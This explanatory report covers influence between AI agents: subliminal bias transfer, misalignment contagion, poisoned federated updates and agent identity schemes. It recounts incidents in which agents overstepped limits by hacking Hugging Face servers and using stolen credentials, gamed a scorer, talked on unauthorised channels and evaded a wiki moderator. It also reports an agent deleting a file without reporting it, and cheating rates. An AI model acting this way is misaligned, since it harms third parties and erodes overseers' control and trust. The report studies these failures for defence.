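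On average, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent name lions 427 times as often as usual, and the sixth about three times as often. But talking about random numbers also made agents name lions more often. Compared with random numbers, the linked numbers made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often, and the sixth about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the difference between linked and random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

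The evidence that truthfulness can spread or decay in this way is weaker. The researchers found numbers that made the model slightly better or worse at TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After a conversation along a chain of three agents, the last one answered 74.2% correctly with the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% with the "deceitful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without a conversation, so talking about either kind of number lowered the score by more than 4 points, while the two kinds differed by only 0.4. The researchers also picked the numbers using the same questions, so the difference might be even smaller on new ones. *Thought Virus* was originally subtitled "Viral Misalignment via Subliminal Prompting", but its listing at the machine-learning conference ICML has "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the results better.

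The bias in these chains was also only partly hidden. The messages never mentioned lions, but they praised a number for no good reason, and a monitor could flag that without knowing what the number does. The link between 613 and lions is specific to one model, so an agent running on another model might adopt the number and pass it on without being affected.

Agents can also pass on an influence without repeating where it came from. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents formed judgments one after another, and some of them saw a small, coordinated set of comments from the social network Threads. The comments also shifted later agents' conclusions, although the agents almost never restated the comments' claims. Keeping the comments out of the later agents' contexts reduced the shift by 54% over two handoffs. The rest evidently came through what the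 earlier agents wrote. A conclusion passed on without its reasoning had little effect, so an agent could ask a peer for only its conclusion to limit this influence, but it would then have less to check.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated dealings with a badly behaved partner affect an agent. Three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. They chatted briefly before each decision. Before and after the game, one agent answered questionnaires about 12 traits. This agent had instructions only to be a competitive player and follow the rules. In some games, the other two players had the same instructions. In others, one valued cooperation and the other had orders to win by any means, including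 lying.

The table shows how that agent's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people, changed over a game. The figures are in percentage points.

| Model | All players alike | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and trait reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
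| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The first column covers games without a malicious player, so those changes come from playing a competitive game. The difference between the first two columns is a better estimate of contagion. It is 11 points for DeepSeek and 30 for Llama, but about 1 point for the other two models. Even for Llama, the agent may have been reacting to betrayal without adopting its partner's values.

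The remedy in the last column first finds traits on which the agent scored above 85% before the game. Before each response, the software repeats the agent's instructions and adds a statement that fits one of those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." By the researchers' criteria, this did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 cases. Repeating the instructions alone often made the agent less cooperative, which isn't very surprising, since they began by telling it that it was a competitive game player.

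However, the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires. An agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably agree with similar statements, whether or not it has become kinder. Counting how often it betrayed other players would be a better test of the remedy.

### Sharing internal states and weights

Some systems let agents exchange information without words. Zhou and colleagues argued that agents lose information whenever they put their internal states into language. LatentMAS, a framework from 2025, avoids this by passing on the states themselves. As a model reads, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses to process later tokens. A LatentMAS agent works on a problem by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. It then passes its stored keys and values to the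 next agent, which continues as if it had done that work itself. Only the last agent has to write an answer, so a filter on messages has no text to check until then.

The stored states may also reveal more than a written message would, because they reflect everything in the sender's context, including its system prompt. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the activations, so a bias might pass directly from one agent to the next through these states. This is an inference from experiments on training. If this does happen, the effect should end when the receiver discards the states, because the exchange doesn't change the receiver's weights.

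In federated training, by contrast, the parties exchange model weights. Several organisations improve a shared model without pooling their private data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends a server the changes in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and sends everyone the new version for another round.

Suppose five companies use this method to train a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Developers can use the scores to train other models. One weight in the preference model controls how much credit an agent gets for asking before it deletes files. Four honest companies send changes to this weight of +0.02, +0.06, +0.14 and +0.18, which average +0.10. The fifth wants agents to stop asking and sends −2.00.

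| How the server combines the updates | Calculation | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | (0.40 − 2.00) / 5 | −0.32 |
| Median | The middle value of the five | +0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the other three | +0.07 |

With an ordinary mean, one company reverses what the other four taught the model, and it can get any result it wants by sending a large enough number. The median and the trimmed mean prevent this. Even if the fifth company sent −200, the median would still be +0.06 and the trimmed mean +0.07. But both are lower than the honest average of +0.10, and the company can pull the result down again in every round. Two attackers would also defeat this trimmed mean, because it drops only one value from each end, and the median fails once attackers are in the majority.

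These rules also suppress honest minorities. Suppose the fifth company is honest and sends +1.00 because its users have lost files in a way the others haven't seen yet. The mean would be +0.28, but the median is only +0.14. An early warning from a single party is often the most valuable thing a safety model could learn from sharing, but taking the median reduces its influence just as it would for an attack.

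A real preference model has millions or billions of weights. An attacker could make a small change to many of them, keeping each within the normal range, so that the model misjudges answers only when a certain phrase appears. Privacy measures can make checking even harder. Some federated systems encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum, which isn't enough to calculate a median.

A company could also unknowingly send a harmful update if it had trained its copy on text from a biased model. All the copies in a federated system start each round with identical weights, so companies that train on text from each other's copies meet the main condition for subliminal learning.

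### What can filtering the text catch?

Filters on training data can remove what is visible in the text, such as harmful answers, planted instructions or the name of the teacher model's favourite animal. They are much less effective against traits that leave only a statistical trace. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave each teacher model one of 16 traits and looked for the character that most revealed it. One teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When the researchers banned that, it began to write 3 too often as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it wrote 8 there instead. A new telltale character appeared after a ban in 102 of 192 combinations of trait, model and format. A teacher that loved snails wrote "snail" when it could no longer use digits, and misspelled the word when that was also banned.

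Bans still help, because a student doesn't absorb everything that stays in the data. In a comparison of a teacher that loved ravens with one that loved snails, the widest ban left their outputs 81% as different as before but reduced the transfer to a quarter of its earlier level. The researchers also halved the transfer without a ban by overriding the small set of components that wrote the trait into the teacher's output, but this requires access to the teacher, which somebody who only receives the data doesn't have.

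Rewriting the data does not reliably stop a trait from passing between models either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), biased teacher models only paraphrased other text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. Training on these paraphrases still raised student models' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A document that argues for good behaviour could therefore pass review and still transmit a bad habit from the model that worded it.

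Other methods look for the trait itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that its method, STIFLE, can find and block subliminal transfer without making the student worse at its task. Amjith and colleagues examined students after training by translating the changes in their weights into words. They identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that had no visible effect on the images the student helped to generate. Each student had learned one simple trait, so a tendency to cheat may be harder to pick out among the many changes made by an ordinary training run.

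A filter is more likely to work when agents only exchange messages, because everything that influences the receiver is in the text it reads. A monitor can question why an agent keeps praising 613, and software can withhold messages that the task doesn't need. Neither can reliably tell how an innocent-looking message will affect the model that reads it, or which comments shaped a peer's opinion. An operator who discovers the problem later can clear the context and any stored notes, but if the model has trained on the messages, the operator has to repair its weights or restore an earlier version. Developers should therefore be stricter about which models' output they train on than about which models' output they let an agent read. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

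## What have agents told each other outside planned experiments?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers planted a message or a trait and tracked where it went. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages that nobody had planned, and investigators could compare many of these messages with the agents' private reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one particular flaw. An agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 shared a message board inside OpenAI's internal software store. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging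 Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. There was too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on. METR caught the analysis agents making errors and can't rule out that they misled it, so its counts are less certain than they appear.

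### What the agents wrote

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted the first message. Its task was impossible, and it asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, apparently without realising that its own post had inspired them.

By the end of July 13 the board held about 63,000 questions, ideas and results, along with more than 5,000 files. Some of the messages were useful warnings. For example, when one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, others concluded after about ten minutes that it would not come back, and they told everyone not to repeat the test. Agents were more careful with such experiments afterwards.

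Agents also picked up conventions from each other. On July 10, an agent found the main message list too crowded, so it made a folder for messages addressed to it and asked others to use the folder. Later that day another agent made its own, and within about seven minutes a third had looked at that folder and copied the idea, reasoning that it would have less to read. By July 13, about 19,500 messages had gone to folders like these.

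Other conventions concerned permission. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, GO to let them proceed or VETO to block a plan. These worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown before taking over a job from a peer that had gone quiet, and the peer thanked it on returning. Another allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then took silence as consent. A third had obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to explore them because no one had posted a HOLD on the board against using them. But the other agents on the board were its peers and had no authority to give it permission.

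### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything, and one of them confirmed that the method gave the right flag for its own task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy the scorer.

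The belief came from a good source, since some agents had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym, which require both the right flag and the right method. OpenAI had set up its own version differently. An agent that checked the board's posts against the paper would have found that they matched. Many agents could therefore have made this mistake independently, and having a second reader check the same paper would not have caught it.

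The board did make the belief easier to take for granted. One message warned that the flag "may fail" the scorer's check. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget asked it for its notes. PHASEONE10841 replied that the scorer was "strict causal", meaning that it would check how an agent had obtained the flag, and expressed no doubt about this. (The first message has no published date, so it may not have been the earlier of the two.)

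The newcomer responded excitedly to the notes and accepted them largely without checking. For instance, it reasoned that it didn't need to inspect one piece of source code because its predecessor already had. It then organised hundreds of agents to look for ways to satisfy or deceive the imaginary check. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. METR believes that these projects accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face.

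The belief also produced false warnings. Agents thought that seeing a flag too early would "poison" them because the scorer would find it in their transcripts, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Agents that thought they were already poisoned saw little value in their runs, which made it easier for others to talk them into experiments that might end those runs. One such agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget. After others urged it to go ahead, it decided that its prospects were probably near zero anyway.

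The agents had no easy way to discover the mistake. Each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report afterward that a flag alone had passed. Some agents arranged for evidence about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted. One attempt revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. METR describes no attempt that revealed whether an answer had passed, though it could not determine how the last one went.

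### Mistakes that the agents corrected

The agents did better with claims they could test. Their virtual computers sometimes reset without warning. An early theory was that the computers were running short of memory, but it lost support after agents with plenty of free memory reported resets too. One agent predicted a wave of resets at a particular time and told others to prepare. The resets did not come, and other agents quickly pointed this out.

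Agents also corrected their own false alarms. Several had set up automatic alerts meant to go off when the scorer ran, then triggered them by accident. They apologised and explained the mistake to the board.

However, correcting one forecast did not stop agents from believing the next. After two large waves of resets, an agent assumed that a third would follow after a similar interval and persuaded others to hurry their plans. This forecast was also wrong. The agents knew the earlier one had been false but still had not recognized that two or three waves were too few to predict from.

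### How the attack spread

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer, because agents hoped to find records there of how other agents had done on ExploitGym. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects, and over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack. Reproducing the result was a sensible way to check that the attack worked, but it gave the agents no evidence about whether they should attack anyone.

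METR's analysts tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
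| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags closely. If they are roughly right, most agents did not say they were following the others. But nearly all of them wanted to learn about the scorer, which they needed to do only because of the false belief. The board could therefore influence what agents did even when they thought they were acting for their own reasons.

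Some agents cited their peers directly. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and "agents adopting goals from one another". In OpenAI's clearest example of the last pattern, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that the user had not asked for this and that it should do no unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

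### How many agents objected?

More than 90% of the 533 agents joined, so at most about 53 stayed out, for whatever reason. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes two that "walked away" but doesn't say how many did so in total. The 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so the figure may miss agents that looked at the board and left immediately.

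Some agents objected to particular tactics but not to the attack. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use. For ethical reasons, a different agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept investigating the company's systems with credentials it had no right to use.

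METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating, and none of them did. Their reasons included that reporting was not their task and that they had no way to report, although they had not looked for one. Some posted their concerns on the unauthorised board instead. For instance, one agent that saw a private key in some logs posted an urgent request to contain the leak, but only other agents on the board read it.

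### Would other agents have joined?

The 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten agents would join an attack if they came across one. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part on the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The messages may have influenced such agents more easily because they helped justify what the agents were already doing.

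According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join these discussions. The agents were running without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents compromised outside systems less than 1% as often when they had the system prompt and software from OpenAI's coding product.

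But a prior inclination to cheat doesn't explain why the agent that had paused carried on after reading GO, and its training may be a better explanation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model whose training included collaboration. OpenAI found that during training, agents without the official collaboration tool occasionally improvised their own channels, and that training then reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. METR did not investigate whether this training made agents follow each other's assignments.

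If the agents joined mainly because they were stuck, OpenAI could prevent much of the problem by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping. If they joined because they tend to defer to peers, an agent doing ordinary work might also adopt a bad goal from a message. To address both possibilities, OpenAI is expanding the rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

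### Home-made signatures

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another after confusing their names, and that its message had set off an action it did not intend. Another agent worried that somebody might be impersonating agents deliberately.

The agents responded by signing messages. An agent posted a public key under its name and attached a signature to each later message. Other agents could check the signature against the key. METR found at least 19 agents that posted keys that day, all within about two and a quarter hours, and 429 signed messages. One agent wrote 90 of these, and three signed only once.

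The scheme had no root of trust, or independently trusted source to confirm who owned each key. If an impostor had been the first to post a key under another agent's name, the impostor's signatures would have passed verification. The scheme could still prevent later mix-ups of the kind the agents had just had.

Some agents checked signatures properly. One verified the first signed message and two later ones before it agreed to a plan. Another asked itself whether it should verify a signature, apparently decided that the message looked genuine, and ran the script without checking. It then told the board that it had acted on signed authorisation, so a reader could easily have assumed that it had verified the signature. Even if it had, the signature would not have shown that the sender had any authority to approve the script.

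OpenAI wiped an earlier version of the board in early July, but agents rebuilt it within days. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and started signing messages too. Agents that never ran at the same time could also pass on more dangerous things. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access.

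### The German wiki

The agents that wrote about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki were probably a separate group. collusion.wiki dates their first successful post to May 24, 2026. They were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. It therefore helped to get an answer from an agent that had already seen the question.

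At first the agents mostly posted lists of useful links. On June 16 they began to address each other directly, and according to Willison they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. Each agent chose its own name and may have used several, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

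Tips could spread quickly. On June 20 an agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked. The day before, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. One posted a warning and directed readers to a backup whose name began with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last. The warning was accurate, but it helped the agents that read it evade a person who was trying to clean up the site.

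The agents abruptly stopped on June 22, apart from some edits in early July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it, and described it as a case of misalignment. Outside researchers have the agents' posts but not their reasoning. They can see that an agent claimed to have used a tip, but not why it trusted the tip or how many others read it and chose not to use it. The wiki may also contain only some of what such agents told each other. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers keep finding more sites where they gathered.

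### Public code repositories

An Anthropic model has also shown this behaviour. In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In a passage that Willison quotes, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

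Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. This seems to have been less serious than the coordination at OpenAI. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents to work as subagents in a similar way to OpenAI. If so, the two cases could have a common cause, and the AISI incident would not show that agents with different training also coordinate in this way.

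### Moltbook

Moltbook is a much larger source of messages between agents, but harder to interpret. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the site grew from 149 agents on January 30, 2026 to over 27,000 by February 5. By then, the agents had written 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in 3,790 communities.

People can post on Moltbook only through an AI assistant, but an owner can tell the assistant what to write, so a post that urges agents to follow some rule may have started with a person. Readers can't tell from the text alone how much the owner contributed, which makes it difficult to use Manik and Wang's count of posts that invite action as evidence that agents teach each other rules on their own.

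At OpenAI, METR could often trace a message back to the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. It matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one. To learn as much about Moltbook, researchers would need the owners' instructions and the agents' records as well as the public posts.

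## What can a receiver establish about the sender?

An agent that receives the warning about Tool X can ask who holds the identity on the message, who answers for that agent, which model and instructions produced the text, and how such a system tends to behave. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. A digital signature can largely establish identity, but no method yet available can establish how an agent will behave next time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes an agent ID with a part for each question: a cryptographic key, a record of the human who delegated the work, a fingerprint of the model, and measurements of the agent's performance over time. Software can check the key and the delegation record exactly, but the measurements describe only the agent's past performance.

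### Who holds the identity?

Suppose Mira signs the warning and sends it to Doug. Mira's software holds two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Here is how an RSA signature works, with toy numbers.

1. Mira's software computes a hash of the message, a number that almost any change to the text would alter. Say the hash is 5.
2. Mira's private key is 7. The software raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
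3. Doug's software has Mira's public key, which consists of the numbers 3 and 33. It raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5.
4. Doug's software hashes the message that arrived. If that hash is also 5, the signature passes.

If someone changed "Refuse to use it" to "Delete it" on the way, the hash might be 6, and the check would fail. Anyone could split a number as small as 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Many newer systems use other mathematics to sign messages.

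A passing check shows that something with access to Mira's private key signed exactly this text, but not when. The warning has no date, so an attacker could send it again a month after the leak was fixed, and it would still pass. Putting the time and the intended recipient into the signed text prevents this. A signature also doesn't show that Mira was acting freely, because an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection will sign whatever the injection tells it to. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, keeps each private key inside an isolated part of the system. That should stop a manipulated agent from giving the key away, but the agent could still ask for a signature on a false message.

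Doug also has to know that the public key is Mira's. The OpenAI agents that signed their messages in July had no root of trust to confirm who owned a key. In *InterSAGE* the root of trust is a registry whose own key every receiver already has. The registry issues each agent a card:

card = Sign(agent's name ‖ agent's public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined. The registry signs the result with its root key. Doug can then use the one key it had from the start to check the card of an agent it has never encountered.

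The receiver now relies on the registry to establish who Mira is before signing and to protect the root key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers stole a commercial signing key and used it to forge login tokens for government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The forged tokens passed because their signatures were mathematically valid.

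Ordinary software should make these checks instead of the model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents were supposed to authenticate each other before doing business but occasionally agreed to skip this step. A program that refuses to deliver unauthenticated messages enforces the step even if the agents agree to skip it.

### Where the identity standards stand

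Agents from different companies increasingly find each other through the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do, where to send it work and how to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on these cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that work goes to the wrong agent. An attacker can also plant instructions in a card's descriptions, which the client's model will read.

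Version 1.0 of the protocol, released in 2026, specifies how to sign a card. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, so that two copies with the same content always produce the same hash. Signing protects against the changed address, but not against instructions planted by the card's own publisher, who can sign whatever they write.

Signing is also optional. Under the specification, cards may carry signatures and clients should verify any they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. Signatures therefore give little protection to a client that accepts unsigned cards, because an attacker can remove the signature. In Ghumare's example, the signature includes the web address where the client can fetch the public key. An attacker who forges a whole card can include their own address instead, and the check will pass. AG2's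 developer guide, *card signing*, accordingly describes the signature as tying a card to a key that the client already trusts. A2A has no standard registry, so each operator has to decide which keys to trust.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on the same problem. In February 2026, it asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Twelve days later, it launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The identity project received more than 600 responses, and in October Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles.

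Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the agency's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and its actions should go into a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and a practical guide is still to come. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this sort of work.

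Several groups are also developing credentials that an agent can carry from one service to another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of these credentials, finds that none can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the product of manipulation. Better standards wouldn't change that, because a credential is a statement about the agent that someone signed before the agent read its latest message.

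### Who answers for the agent?

Signatures can also link an agent to a person. Mira's owner, Andy, might sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to Mira, and that Mira may read and send Andy's email until the end of the month. Mira's software attaches the signed statement to the warning. A stranger who trusts Andy's key can then check Andy's signature on the statement and Mira's on the warning. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), these checks establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, but the agent's reliability is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

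In practice many owners skip the statement and give the agent their own password. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August that this makes it hard to tell who carried out an action. If Mira writes from Andy's account, a recipient can't tell a warning that Andy typed from one that Mira picked up on a public site. NIST is also wary of relying on the owner to approve each step, because people who are constantly asked for approval start giving it by reflex.

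If the receiver knows who is responsible, it has someone to ask about the warning and someone to blame if the warning turns out to be malicious. This may deter owners from letting their agents send false warnings, but how much depends on the law, which is unsettled. At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Existing law on delegation was developed for human representatives.

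Andy's statement covers what Mira may do for Andy but gives Mira no authority over other people's agents. If the receiver works for another company, "Refuse to use it" is only advice from a peer. Doug also works for Andy, but it should not treat the rule as an order just because Andy vouches for Mira. It should look for Andy's signature on the rule itself. At the conference, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised a similar concern about purchases: an agent may present a valid login even though nobody has verified that its owner wanted the specific action it is about to take.

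### Which model and instructions are running?

A sender can claim to be an unmodified copy of a well-tested model. There are three main ways to check.

Attestation relies on secure hardware. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When software loads, the chip hashes it. To prevent the sender from replaying an old answer, the receiver sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The receiver checks the chip's certificate against the manufacturer's root key, then compares the hash with the published hash of the model it expects.

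Attestation adds little computing overhead. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that running a model in the protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. But the receiver has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing under $1,000 to monitor a server's memory traffic and extract the keys behind Intel's attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is easiest for its operator, and the operator may be the party the receiver doubts.

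A cryptographic proof of inference needs no special hardware. The sender publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then supplies a proof that running those weights on a given input produces a given output. The receiver can check the proof much faster than it could run the model, but producing the proof is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a computation that normally takes about a second or less. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. Proving has probably become faster since, but at that speed it was practical only for rare, important messages.

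If the receiver has a copy of the model, it can instead repeat part of the computation. With TOPLOC, a method that Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the sender saves a compressed record of the model's internal numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The receiver runs the finished text through its own copy and compares the resulting numbers with the record. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every substituted model or prompt. But the receiver needs the full input, which may include the sender's private files.

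All three methods identify a model, or a model and its input, which is far from enough to predict what an agent will do. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, yet Doug refused the researcher's request to move files and Mira complied. An attestation of the weights would have been identical for both agents, because their different responses came from their contexts and perhaps from randomness in how the model chose its words.

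A chip could also hash the system prompt and the memory files. The receiver would then learn that they matched some earlier version, but it could not judge their content unless the owner disclosed it, and few owners would publish an agent's memory of their email. The hash would also change whenever the agent saved a note, and it would miss edits to any document that the memory only linked to. Ash's memory held only a link to its "constitution", so the hash of that memory would not have changed when the outsider rewrote the document.

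### How does the system tend to behave?

A receiver that knows which model it is dealing with can look up that model's test results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

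The table combines figures from the tracker with those in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
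| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An agent that has worked successfully with GPT-6.2 Astra has learned almost nothing about Gemini 3.8 Flash. Knowing the developer helps somewhat, since iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But the three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so identifying a sender only as "an agent from Google" leaves out most of what the receiver would want to know. If an owner switches an agent to another model without changing its key, the agent's past record can also become useless.

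Even the best score leaves some risk of cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to 0% because agents meet temptations to cheat many times a day. If each of 100 tasks carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one instance would be 55%.

Good results on cheating also provide little evidence about other weaknesses. When Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, two Google models did best. Fifteen attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was compromised 94.3% of the time. This test matters more than the one for cheating to a receiver worried about planted messages, because even an honest agent may relay a lie it believes.

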